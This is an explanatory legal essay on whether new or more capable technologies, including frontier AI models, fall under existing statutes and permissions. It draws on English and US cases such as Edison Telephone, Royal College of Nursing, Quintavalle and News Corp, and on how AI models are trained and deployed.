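# When a More Capable AI System Counts as a New Kind of Activity Under Law

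## What it means for an activity to be permitted

Lawmakers write rules for the technology they know. A parliament that regulates telegraphs has telegraph wires in mind, and an agency that licenses a nuclear reactor examines the design the applicant submits. When someone later does the same job by other means, or does far more with the same means, a court or regulator must decide whether the old rules still apply. This problem dates back at least to the telephone. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it more urgent, because developers release more capable systems every few months, while a statute can take years to pass and longer to amend.

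A permission regime is the set of rules on who may carry on an activity. The authorised practice is the activity as people carried it on when the law or the regulator allowed it. If a later version differs from the authorised practice only in degree, the existing rules still apply. If it differs in kind, meaning that the law puts it in another category, someone has to make a new decision. Much of the current argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

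### Four starting positions

Whether it helps or hurts for an activity to count as new depends on how the law regulates that kind of activity. An activity may be free unless a rule forbids it. It may be exempt from a ban or a duty as long as it meets certain conditions. It may require a licence or approval in advance, or the legislature may have banned it outright.

In English law, an activity is permitted unless something makes it unlawful, and in 1979 the police benefited from this rule. James Malone, an antique dealer on trial for handling stolen goods, learned in court that the police had obtained one of his telephone conversations, and he sued. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984) contains a full account of the English judgment. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, considered whether the tapping amounted to any existing wrong. Officers who search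 a house without authority commit trespass, but Post Office staff had made these recordings from wires outside the subscriber's premises, so nobody had trespassed. Nobody owned the words passing along the line, English law recognised no general right of privacy, and the Post Office owed its customers no duty of confidence. Unlike a search, tapping therefore needed no authorisation, and it could "lawfully be done simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful". AI developers in the United States and Europe have generally started from the same position, since nobody needs a licence merely to train a model.

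How a ban affects new things depends on how its drafters describe what they are banning. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, British ministers controlled drugs one substance or one group at a time, after an advisory council had assessed the harm. Manufacturers altered a molecule slightly and sold the result as a "legal high". According to the explanatory notes to the *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, the European drug monitoring centre counted 101 new substances in the EU in 2014, up from 24 in 2009. Britain had controlled more than 500 substances since 2010 but could not catch up, because each control required evidence of harm, which was scarce for new products. The 2016 Act instead bans the production and supply of any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it, apart from exempted ones. The UK Police Law Blog explains that the Act classes drugs by their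 effect on the brain rather than their formulation. Showing that a molecule is new, which could be a complete defence under the 1971 Act, therefore does not help a seller under the 2016 Act.

A ban this wide would cover coffee and beer, so the *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* lists exemptions in Schedule 1, which the Secretary of State can amend under section 3. Some exemptions have conditions. Food, for example, is exempt only if people ordinarily consume it as food and it contains no prohibited ingredient. If a drinks company adds a newly invented stimulant that no food law authorises, the drink loses its exemption and the ban applies.

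It does so even more directly where the law requires approval. *Regulation (EU) 2015/2283 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) lets a company sell a "novel food" only once the European Union has authorised it and entered it on a list. Roughly, a food is novel if people in the Union did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997. The company's lawyers therefore have good reason to argue that its product is old, the opposite of what the sellers of legal highs argued. The regulation has a separate procedure for settling whether a food is novel.

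### Four questions behind "does the old rule cover this?"

People who ask whether an old rule covers a new thing may be asking whether the words of an old statute extend to it, whether an existing permission extends to it, whether a change to an approved thing needs a new approval, or whether lawmakers should make a new distinction. The interception of telephone calls in Britain raised all four questions, and the judgments and official papers that the European Court of Human Rights reviewed show how much the four questions differ.

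In 1880 an English court held, in a case against the Edison Telephone Company, that a telephone conversation was a "telegraphic communication" under the Telegraph Acts, the first of which Parliament had passed before telephones existed. As a result, a Post Office official who improperly disclosed a call committed the same offence as one who disclosed a telegram.

In 1957 a committee under Lord Birkett considered how far an existing ministerial power extended, which is a separate question from what the word "telegraph" means. Ministers had authorised the opening of letters by warrant since early times, although no Post Office statute expressly gave them this power. Until 1937 the Post Office gave the police telephone intercepts without a warrant, on the view that whoever operates a telephone system may listen to it. That year the government decided that a minister should approve each interception,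 and reasoned that the old power over letters was wide enough to include calls. The committee found that reasoning hard to resist.

Each warrant a minister signed named a person and an address or telephone number, and it lasted at most two months before renewal. Any change to those details required fresh authority from the minister or a senior official acting for him, and the police needed separate warrants to intercept a suspect's post and telephone. Lawyers and engineers call such rules change control. They start from a valid approval and compare any altered version with a baseline, the version that the authority approved.

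Megarry could only raise the question of whether Parliament should make a new rule. He wrote that telephone tapping "cries out for legislation", but he thought a court would have great difficulty creating the offices and detailed safeguards that a proper system would need. The government declined to legislate in 1980, partly because a statute would have let the courts inquire into secret operations. Four years later, in *Malone v The United Kingdom*, the European Court held that English law did not define the authorities' discretion with reasonable clarity and so failed to give citizens the minimum legal protection. Parliament passed an interception statute in 1985.

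Whether a statute covers an activity, whether the activity is permitted, and whether it should be permitted are separate questions. The Edison decision brought telephone calls within the Telegraph Acts, but ninety-nine years later Megarry still had to decide whether the police could record them. He held that they could, without endorsing the arrangement. People can confuse similar questions about AI. Someone who says that a retrained model is "really a new system" may mean that a statutory definition does not fit it, that the company's permission does not cover it, that the retraining calls for another review, or that the legislature ought to act. A court can rule on whether the definition fits, but it should not rule on whether the law ought to be different.

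### What an AI model is, and what can change about it

The AI models at issue are computer programs that have learned patterns from data, unlike older software, which followed instructions that programmers wrote by hand. Each model has a very large number of simple processing units joined by connections. Numbers called weights set the strength of those connections, and training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

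The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model very large amounts of text, images or other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance with worked examples or by rewarding good answers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and several AI laws use it as a threshold. Inference happens after training, each time someone sends a request to the finished model.

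Some developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and let customers send requests over the internet, either through a website or from other programs through an application programming interface (API). These developers can monitor use, add safeguards or cut a customer off. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can tamper with such open-weight models and use them without oversight, and that release is irreversible. A regulator would therefore find it hard to enforce a condition imposed after release.

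A model is also only one part of what a customer uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, content filters and other software. Additional software can also turn a model into an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps and operates other programs to do so. Bengio and colleagues write that agents, unlike earlier generative systems, can take actions that directly affect their surroundings and the systems they connect to.

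This matters to the law because capability can rise while the product name stays the same. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier improvements came mostly from larger training runs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) traces the shift to o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024 after training it to reason about a question before answering. Such a model reliably does better on many tasks when it has longer to think, with no change to its weights. Tools can have a similar effect. When Anthropic let its Claude Fable 5 model keep notes in a file during a card game, the model's performance improved three times as much as an earlier model's had with the same aid.

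Conversely, one name can cover different systems, or two names can cover one model. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in what its documentation calls "two configurations". Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards. When these detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights with some safeguards lifted, and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, so the substitution made a practical difference.

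Anthropic said that fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved such a handover, but according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100 per cent, and professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. Anthropic later revised the biology safeguards so that they blocked fewer harmless requests, but kept the name Fable 5. A drug's contents can also vary under one name. British officials found that packets of "Black Mamba" from one supplier did not always contain the same mixture.

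A rule that applies to the product name would treat every version of Fable 5 alike. A rule that applies to the weights would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one system. A rule that applies to what a user can get the system to do would treat them as two, and revising a safeguard may produce a third. Such a revision is a deployment change, which alters who can use a model, what tools it controls or how much human review it gets, but leaves the model itself the same.

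### A new regulatory class, or old law adapted?

Most AI law before 2022 was written with task-specific systems in mind. To build one, a developer chooses a task, such as predicting which borrowers will repay, collects past cases with known outcomes and trains a model to reproduce them. The developer of a general-purpose model instead hides words in ordinary text and trains the model to fill them in. The resulting model can draft contracts, write software or tell stories, though nobody trained it specifically for any of these. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, compare a task-specific system to a calculator and a general-purpose model to a computer. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made general-purpose models a legal class with its own obligations, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) traces the regulatory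 concept to that Act.

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) try to separate differences of degree between the two types of AI from differences in kind, and they find four differences that call for different policies. General-purpose models have no common purpose that a rule could target. They are hard to test because, without a defined task, there is no right answer to check against. They raise legal problems that task-specific systems seldom did, including defamation and help with weapons. They also pass through a long chain of companies, each of which may alter them.

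Wang and colleagues want regulators to target the uses and consequences of general-purpose models rather than the models themselves, because a model's applications share little except technical properties such as size and training compute. They warn that technical definitions invite evasion, citing the EU's rules on genetically modified crops. Those rules targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which alter genes at random and may be no safer. They would accept a rule triggered by technical properties only where a rule about consequences is impractical, where the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and where the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Their main candidate for such a rule is catastrophic misuse.

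Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, doubts that new classes of activity are often needed. Contract, criminal law and tort (the law of compensation for wrongs) already apply to anyone who does harm, whatever the means. Legislatures that write special rules for a young technology have to guess how it will develop, and the largest companies influence those guesses. The rules are then hard to revise. Dickinson thinks new law should be rare, modest and general.

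Dickinson and Wang and colleagues all distrust rules that name a technology, but they disagree about what happens when general law applies too late or no defendant can be identified. Wang and colleagues have the stronger case on this point. Liability usually depends on harm that the defendant could foresee, and courts are reluctant to blame the maker of a general-purpose product for what customers do with it. Telephone makers, for example, are not held liable for crimes that people plan by telephone. Once a second company has retrained a model, it may also be impossible to tell whose work caused the harm. Dickinson's general law would still be in force, but developers might seldom be held liable under it.

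Their scepticism about model-level rules is harder to reconcile with the events of June 2026. Anthropic decided that the new model was too dangerous for unrestricted release because of what it could do in tests, before any customer had put it to a particular use. The remedy, though, was to limit access and the requests the model would answer, while the weights were the same for everyone.

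## How courts decide whether an old statute covers a new technology

English judges deciding whether an old statute covers a new technology start from the always-speaking principle. In *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v HMRC*, a UK Supreme Court decision, Hamblen and Burrows (2023) describe it as a general rule that courts interpret a statute in the light of what has changed since Parliament passed it. The change may be in technology, scientific understanding, social attitudes or the law itself, even if nobody could have foreseen it. The rule does not apply only where the words, context and purpose of a provision clearly tie it to the past. The two judges justify the rule on practical grounds, since Parliament could not realistically keep most statutes up to date by amending them.

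Under the principle, words keep their original meaning. Lord Bingham, a senior judge in the House of Lords when it was Britain's highest court, gave the example of the 1689 ban on "cruel and unusual punishments". The meaning of the phrase has not changed, but a modern court would apply it to many punishments that people accepted at the time. A court therefore still has to decide whether a new invention falls under the old word. To do so, English judges use a passage from a 1981 dissent by Lord Wilberforce.

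### The Wilberforce test

A statute of 1861 made it a crime to unlawfully use a drug or an instrument to bring on a miscarriage. The Abortion Act 1967 created a defence that applied "when a pregnancy is terminated by a registered medical practitioner" and certain other conditions were met. All the methods in use in 1967 were surgical. In 1971 doctors first reported a method that used a drug, prostaglandin, to make the womb contract until it expelled the foetus. The treatment took eighteen hours on average and could last thirty.

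The House of Lords' *Royal College of Nursing v Department of Health and Social Security* (1981) breaks the abortion procedure into nine steps. A doctor inserted one tube into the womb and, later, another into a vein. A nurse could do everything else, including starting the pump, connecting a second drug, adjusting the flow and adding fresh supplies. Both sides agreed that the drugs caused the abortion and that the tubes did not. The doctor left instructions and stayed on call, but the nurse might never need to call. The health department had advised that this was lawful. The Royal College of Nursing, the nurses' professional body, feared that its members were committing crimes and asked the courts for a ruling.

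Wilberforce thought it fair to presume that an Act's policy is aimed at the state of affairs Parliament knew of when it passed the Act. A court may hold that the Act also covers new facts if they belong to the "same genus of facts" as those for which Parliament formed its policy, or if the Act has a clear purpose that the court can fulfil only by extending it.

How freely a court may use these grounds depends on the nature of the Act and the strictness of its wording. Judges should be less willing to extend an Act that Parliament designed to be restrictive than one it designed to be permissive, and much less willing where the new subject is "different in kind or dimension" from the old one. They may never fill gaps in an Act. If the answer cannot be found in the Act itself, a judge may not supply one by asking what Parliament would have done if it had thought of the new case.

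These elements overlap. "Genus" is Latin for "kind", so something different in kind can hardly belong to the same genus, and Hamblen and Burrows treat the two phrases as opposites. "Dimension" does add something. The new method was still abortion, in a hospital, on a doctor's orders, but Wilberforce thought the extent of the nurses' part gave it "a new dimension". The rule against filling gaps is the hardest to observe, because a judge looking for a clear purpose comes close to guessing at Parliament's wishes. To avoid guessing, the judge must be able to show the purpose from the enacted words and their background.

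Applying his own test, Wilberforce found against the department. People disagreed deeply about the Act's subject, so he thought courts should hold it to what Parliament had fairly authorised. He also noted that four other Acts on medicines, three of them older than this one, covered anyone acting on a doctor's directions. Parliament had known how to include nurses and had not done so. Lord Edmund-Davies agreed, and called the department's reading "redrafting with a vengeance".

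The other three judges disagreed. Lord Diplock pointed out that the Act required treatment to take place in ordinary hospitals, where doctors, nurses and other staff work as a team. He concluded that the doctor had to prescribe the treatment and remain in charge throughout, but did not have to carry out every step personally. Lord Keith read "termination" as the whole course of treatment rather than the moment when the pregnancy ended. Lord Roskill relied on the section that let people with a conscientious objection refuse to "participate" in treatment, which made sense only if the Act covered people other than the doctor. The department won by three votes to two, although five of the nine judges who heard the case across three courts thought the nurses' part was unlawful.

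Later courts took their test from Wilberforce's dissent because it set out a general method, while the majority explained only what this Act meant. His method did not depend on his conclusion, so a judge could accept all of it and still decide, as Diplock did, that supervised nursing was within the purpose of the Act. The House of Lords adopted the passage in 2003 in a case about cloned embryos, and Hamblen and Burrows worked through it phrase by phrase twenty years later.

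### The telephone

In 1880, the judges in *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London* decided that a telephone was a telegraph under the Telegraph Act 1869, which gave the Postmaster-General a monopoly on sending telegrams. According to the judgment, the definition of a telegraph included "any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by means of electric signals". Telegraph operators at the time sent messages by interrupting a current to produce clicks in Morse code, while the telephone carried the human voice by an entirely different process.

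Two eminent physicists testified that the difference between the telephone and the telegraph mattered. Thomson, in *Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880*, had to explain away his own *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article, which defined a telegraph in what he now called "exceedingly general" terms. He swore that he had not been thinking of Bell's or Edison's telephone when he wrote it, and that neither could correctly be called a telegraph. George Stokes also swore that the telephone was a novel apparatus.

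Mr Justice Stephen accepted that nobody in Parliament had been thinking of telephones, but he held that Parliament had used words wide enough to cover future discoveries about sending information by electricity. His main reason came from an earlier Act, passed in 1863, which let telegraph companies dig up streets, hang wires over roads and put posts on roofs. He thought it would be absurd if that Act's powers and duties depended on how the electricity carried the message.

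In Wilberforce's terms, the telephone belonged to the same genus as the telegraph because the Acts were about companies that ran wires to carry messages. Thomson may have been right about the physics, but a telephone company had to dig up the same streets. The Edison company might have done better under another part of Wilberforce's test, under which judges should hesitate to extend a restrictive provision. A monopoly is restrictive because it limits everyone except its holder.

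The decision also left some doubt about its scope. In 1898 a member of Parliament asked whether any court had treated a telephone as a telegraph for purposes other than the monopoly. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, the minister replied by quoting the court's conclusion that a telephone was a telegraph within the meaning of the two Acts, and he called those words "very wide".

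### Cloned embryos

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 was harder to apply, because its definition of an embryo seemed to include fertilisation, the one feature the new technique lacked. The Act set up an authority to license the creation and use of human embryos outside the body, and it defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In cell nuclear replacement, the technique that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with that of another cell, and no sperm fertilises the egg.

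Bruno Quintavalle, who led a campaign group called the ProLife Alliance, asked the High Court to rule that the Act did not cover embryos made in this way. Mr Justice Crane agreed in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* on 15 November 2001. Klotzko explains in *A Cloning Emergency in Britain* that the ruling removed the legal basis for cloning embryos for research and the means of stopping anyone from trying to clone a baby. The authority had meant to prevent attempts to clone a baby by refusing a licence, but after the ruling nobody needed one. Cloning was lawful because no law prohibited it, as telephone tapping had been in the Malone case.

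Ministers introduced an emergency Bill to ban reproductive cloning, and it completed its passage on 29 November, fourteen days after the judgment (Hansard, 2001). The government left the question of research cloning to the appeal. A minister later reported that the Court of Appeal had unanimously overturned Crane's ruling on 18 January, so the 1990 Act did apply to cloned embryos (Hansard, 2002).

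The House of Lords came to the same conclusion in March 2003. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, the judges held that the words "where fertilisation is complete" fixed the time from which the Act protected an embryo and did not limit how the embryo could be created. Parliament had passed the Act to protect live human embryos outside the body, and the judges reasoned, almost in the words of Wilberforce's second ground, that the court could fulfil that purpose only by including cloned ones.

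Emily Jackson, a legal academic who was also a member of the licensing authority, explained in the Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* how the judges avoided filling a gap in the Act. They could not ask what Parliament would have wanted for cloned embryos, so they asked what it had *not* intended. They concluded that Parliament could not have meant to distinguish between two ways of making an embryo when it knew of only one. Jackson welcomed the result but warned that further discoveries might strain the Act's wording "beyond breaking point".

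In the Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, Bruno Quintavalle argued that the judges had their history wrong. A 1984 official inquiry had described creating embryos without fertilisation, as had the government's policy paper and debates in Parliament. Section 3(3)(d) of the Act even made one kind of nuclear replacement a crime. He believed Parliament had known about cloning and meant to ban it.

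This is a serious criticism, because the judges' argument depended on Parliament not knowing about the new method. If Parliament had known of both methods, its choice of the word "fertilisation" would look deliberate. But section 3(3)(d) made it a crime to replace the nucleus of a cell *of an embryo*, and the Dolly technique uses an egg that has not become one. The section shows that Parliament had considered something close to the new method, but not that it had considered the method itself. Quintavalle's reading also would not have produced the ban he says Parliament wanted, because it would have left cloned embryos outside the Act, neither licensed nor, until the emergency statute, banned.

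### Digital newspapers

News Corp, the publisher of *The Times* and *The Sun*, lost a similar argument in 2023. Britain charged value added tax (VAT) on most goods and services but set the rate at zero for "newspapers". The company claimed the zero rate for digital editions it sold between 2010 and 2016, which people read on tablets, phones and websites. A tribunal had found that the digital and printed editions had the same or very similar content, and that readers regarded them as fundamentally the same. The zero rate was meant to promote literacy, spread knowledge and keep public debate informed, and a tablet edition served those purposes just as well as a printed one.

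Hamblen and Burrows gave the leading judgment against the company. European law, which still governed the tax in those years, required courts to read such exemptions strictly and did not let Britain extend its zero rates beyond those in force at the end of 1975. The judges therefore had to apply the always-speaking principle at "the less liberal end of the scale". They asked what people in 1975 would have regarded as the defining features of a newspaper. They concluded that it was printed on something physical and that a buyer could read it without owning a separate device. Digital editions had neither feature, and for tax purposes they were services rather than goods, so the judges considered the difference "one of kind not merely degree".

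The judges still accepted that the word would cover newspapers set by computer or printed in colour, and probably those printed on some new material that replaced paper. Parliament extended the zero rate to digital editions from May 2020, once European law allowed it.

Lord Leggatt agreed that the company should lose but disagreed about the method. He thought the always-speaking principle too general to be much use, because different kinds of change call for different treatment. If a word's meaning has changed since the statute was passed, courts should apply the original meaning. A law of 1487, for example, required a jury of "twelve sad men". "Sad" then meant sober and discreet, and the later change in the word did not change the requirement. But courts should apply present-day values to statutory words such as "reasonable" or "cruelty". They should also use present-day science, as the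 House of Lords did when it held that "bodily harm" in an Act of 1861 could include psychiatric injury.

In Leggatt's view, a court has no more reason to presume that a statute covers a new invention than to presume that it does not. He took the well-known example of a rule against vehicles in a park and asked whether it would apply to skateboards. The answer depends on what "vehicle" can mean and what the rule is for, and the method is the same whether skateboards came before or after the rule. A general word can come to apply to more objects without changing its meaning.

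He illustrated this with two early cases about bicycles, neither of which was decided on the ground that bicycles were new. In 1879 a court held that a bicycle was a "carriage" under a law against furious driving, because a fast bicycle endangered people on foot. A year later another court held that a bicycle was not a "carriage" for which the keeper of a road could charge a toll.

Leggatt also thought it wrong to ask whether people in 1972, when the zero rate began, would have understood "newspapers" to include digital editions. They obviously would not have, since every newspaper was then on paper. He found that the word could naturally have a wide or a narrow sense, since plenty of readers would have said they read their newspaper on a tablet. He chose between the two based on the type of provision. A zero rate detracts from the main aim of a taxing Act, and Parliament's list of zero-rated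 items had little logic to reason from, including oranges, for example, but not orange juice. Since there were rational grounds for treating digital editions differently, such as the cost of the device needed to read them, the strict rule required the narrower sense.

Leggatt's approach is the more convincing of the two. If a court takes a word's defining features from how people used it before an invention existed, it will nearly always find that the invention lacks one. Every telegraph in 1869 sent coded signals, and every human embryo that Parliament knew of in 1990 came from fertilisation. Edison's company and Quintavalle might therefore have won under that method. News Corp's real obstacle was the strict European rule, on which all five judges relied, so the case gives weaker support than it seems to for the idea that moving a product from paper to software makes it different in kind.

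### Criminal statutes and fair warning

Judges have a further reason for caution when a wide reading would make someone a criminal. In McBoyle v. United States (1931), a jury had convicted William McBoyle of taking a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. Prosecutors charged him under a 1919 federal Act on the theft of motor vehicles, which Congress had defined to include cars, lorries, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle "not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fitted those words, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that in everyday speech such words call up a picture of something moving on land, and that people should have fair warning, in ordinary language, of what the law will punish. Congress added aircraft to the Act in 1945.

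Aeroplanes were familiar by 1919, and Holmes noted that nobody seems to have mentioned them while Congress was considering the Act. Their absence from the list therefore counted against including them. In the cloning case, Parliament's supposed ignorance of the technology counted in favour of covering it, because a legislature cannot mean to leave out what it does not know about. The more surprising an invention is, the harder it is to argue that the drafters chose their words to exclude it.

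The need for fair warning does not always favour a narrow reading. The cyclist of 1879 faced a criminal charge too, but Parliament had written "any sort of carriage" and had legislated against the same danger to pedestrians. In the nurses' case, the Abortion Act provided a defence, so a narrow reading would have exposed thousands of doctors and nurses to prosecution for treatment they had given openly for years. Keith admitted some relief at not having to reach that result.

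Judges can also misuse the idea. In 1963 the English Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had wired a French window so that his wife received a severe electric shock when she opened it. The 1861 Act prohibited setting a "spring gun, mantrap, or other engine" to cause serious injury. The court read "engine" in its modern sense of a machine, but in 1861 the word covered any product of human ingenuity. Leggatt considered the modern reading a mistake. If the word had been ambiguous in 1861, the court could have chosen the narrower sense in the defendant's favour, but a later change in ordinary English could not reduce the scope of the offence.

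### How generally to describe the purpose

The main objection to the Wilberforce test is that a judge can reach either answer by describing the Act's purpose, or the genus, more broadly or more narrowly. The judges in each of the cases had at least two descriptions to choose from.

| Case | Narrow description | Broad description | Which prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison Telephone (1880) | Control the sending of coded electric signals | Control companies that send messages along wires | Broad |
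| Royal College of Nursing (1981) | Stop anyone but doctors from carrying out abortions | Make abortion available in safe conditions under a doctor's charge | Broad, by 3–2 |
| Quintavalle (2003) | Regulate embryos made by fertilisation | Regulate live human embryos outside the body | Broad |
| News Corp (2023) | Relieve printed newspapers of tax | Promote literacy and informed debate | Narrow |

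The nurses' case is the best evidence for the objection, since all five judges had the same Act and the same agreed facts. Wilberforce thought Parliament had wanted to keep unqualified people from using the methods of 1967. Diplock thought it had wanted to widen the grounds for abortion and ensure that abortions were done with proper skill and hygiene. Each judge's conclusion about the nurses followed almost automatically from the purpose he had stated.

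The statute's words limit the choice, because a court can use purpose only to choose among meanings that the words can bear. Hamblen and Burrows observed that an online rolling news service also informs public debate, yet nobody would call it a newspaper. A court could use such a broad purpose to rule out some readings of "newspaper", but not to decide which of the remaining ones was right.

The rest of the statute is also evidence of its purpose. Stephen could support his view that the Telegraph Acts were about wires by pointing to all the sections on streets, posts and roofs. A description of the purpose is better if it explains more of what Parliament enacted. The broad reading in Quintavalle fits its statute well, because a licensing system for embryos outside the body would make little sense if scientists could escape it by using a different method. News Corp's reading fits poorly, because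 Parliament's list would have been much longer if it had wanted to free everything that promotes literacy from tax.

These checks do not always produce an answer. Diplock's description explained why the Abortion Act required hospitals and allowed people to refuse to take part, while Wilberforce's explained why Parliament had named only doctors and left out a phrase it had used for nurses elsewhere. Each accounted for provisions that were awkward for the other. The test then identifies what judges need to argue about, and the result depends on which provisions they find more important.

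### Is a neural network a computer program?

In February 2026, the UK Supreme Court had to choose a level of generality for AI. The company Emotional Perception had applied for a patent on a system that recommends music and other files likely to produce a similar emotional response in the user. The system used an artificial neural network, the type of program that underlies today's AI models, with weights set by training. Following a European treaty, the Patents Act 1977 bars patents for "a program for a computer" if the application covers the program "as such", so the company wanted its network to count as something other than a computer program.

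According to NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026), Emotional Perception AI argued that a computer has a central processor that carries out a sequence of logical instructions. A neural network can be built as a circuit with no such processor. The company maintained that this circuit has no sequence of instructions either, and that a network running on an ordinary computer works the same way and should be treated the same. The patent office replied that the network's weights are the instructions. The High Court sided with the company, and the Court of Appeal sided with the patent office (MacKenzie and Leishman, *The UK Supreme Court's decision on the patentability of computer-implemented AI inventions*, 2026).

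In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court found the Court of Appeal's definition of a computer, "a machine which processes information", too broad because it would cover an oven, a smoke detector and an old-fashioned jukebox. The court found the company's definition too narrow. According to the summary of the judgment, that definition would tie the law to one technology that happens to be common now, excluding older analogue computers and the quantum computers that engineers are developing. The judges settled on a definition between the two, under which a program is a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data in a desired way. A neural network fits that description, whatever hardware it runs on.

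Training, not a programmer, produces a network's instructions, but the judges saw no justification for a legal distinction between instructions made by a computer and those made by a human, according to *Artificial Neural Networks are "programs for computers"* (Vade, 2026). It also didn't matter to them whether a manufacturer had fixed the trained weights permanently into a circuit.

The company nevertheless won its appeal. The UK Supreme Court followed the European Patent Office's practice and held that an application falls outside the exclusion if it involves any physical hardware, however ordinary, because it then covers more than a program "as such". A neural network cannot run without hardware, and the application also mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device. The court sent the case back to the UK patent office to decide which features contributed to the invention's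 technical character, and whether the invention was new and inventive enough for a patent.

Putting the network in an old category thus settled much less than the parties had expected. The ruling will make it hard to argue in British patent law that a trained model is too novel to be a computer program. But a model is not necessarily a "program" under every other statute that uses the word, just as a bicycle did not count as a carriage for road tolls.

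## How far an existing permission stretches to a new method

Edison's company had no licence and argued that it did not need one. A chartered bank, or a power company entitled to run wires across a farm, starts from a stronger position because it already has permission for something. When it wants to use a new method, it argues that its permission always covered that method. Courts then have to decide how much the permission covers, usually at the request of someone who would lose from a broad reading, such as a competitor or the landowner.

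### What a US bank may do

National banks in the United States can do only what federal law authorises. The National Bank Act of 1863 lists their powers, which include taking deposits and lending money, and adds "such incidental powers as shall be necessary to carry on the business of banking". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises these banks, rules on what those words allow.

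In 1963 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) ruled that national banks could act as travel agents. South Shore National Bank in Massachusetts bought the fourth-largest travel bureau in New England and ran it as a department, and forty-two independent travel agents sued. In *Arnold Tours, Inc. v. Camp* (1972), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled against the bank.

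The defendants argued that a travel agency basically does two things, acting as the customer's agent and supplying information, and that banks had always done both. The court thought this left out most of the business, because travel agents also act for airlines and shipping lines, promote them and look for new customers. The bank also noted that another bank, in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, had opened a travel department in 1865, and that others had helped immigrants send money home and buy steamship tickets for relatives. The judges replied that banks had done this on a small scale and mostly without charge. Even in 1967, only 122 of about 4,700 national banks ran travel agencies.

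The court agreed with the OCC that "necessary" did not mean indispensable. A bank could do anything "convenient or useful" in connection with an established activity under one of its listed powers. South Shore's travel department was convenient for the bank, as any profitable sideline would be, but that was not enough, because the judges could find no listed power that it helped the bank exercise.

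Five years later, several car-leasing companies tried to stop banks in Washington State from leasing cars. A customer usually chose a car at a dealer's. The bank checked the customer's credit, took ownership of the car and collected monthly payments, while the customer paid for insurance and repairs. Most leases ran for two or three years. If the car sold afterward for less than the value stated in the lease, the customer made up the difference. The bank therefore recovered its money with a return, much as if it had lent the customer the price of the car.

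In *M & M Leasing Corporation v. Seattle First National Bank* (1977), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that such leases were incidental to the listed power to lend money "on personal security". The leasing companies objected that banks, customers and government agencies treated leases and loans as distinct. The judges accepted this but said the "functional interchangeability" of the two was what mattered. They recalled that in 1702 the English chief justice Sir John Holt had refused to recognise promissory notes as negotiable, although merchants already used them that way. Parliament soon overruled him by statute.

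Two methods are functionally equivalent when they do the same job, whatever their legal form or machinery. The answer depends largely on whether one considers the customer or the lender. To a customer, a car hired for a day and a car leased for three years both provide transport. The court still excluded daily rentals, repairs, spare parts and any lease that the bank would have to renew to get its money back, all of which would give the bank work or risks that a lender does not have. A bank also had to rely mainly on the customer's ability to pay, not on the car's market value. The judges therefore compared leases with loans mainly from the lender's side, which gave them firmer limits than the customer's side would have.

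The same court applied the test again in *National Retailers Corporation of Arizona v. Valley National Bank of Arizona* (1979) and held that a bank could not sell an information service to retailers.

The US Supreme Court loosened the link to the listed powers in NationsBank v. VALIC (1995). The OCC had allowed a bank's brokerage subsidiary to sell annuities, contracts in which a customer pays money in and later receives a series of payments, and an insurance company that sold annuities sued. The Court held unanimously that the "business of banking" extends beyond the powers listed in the Act, and that the OCC has discretion, within reasonable bounds, to decide how far. It said that running a general travel agency, for example, might exceed those bounds.

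The bank in that case also had to show that annuities were unlike insurance, because another statute let national banks sell insurance only in places with no more than 5,000 inhabitants. Insurance companies had traditionally sold annuities, but the Court accepted the OCC's view that the modern annuity was essentially an investment. It gave more weight to what the product did for customers than to the kind of company that had traditionally sold it. The Court reached both conclusions partly by deferring to the agency, under a doctrine it abandoned in 2024.

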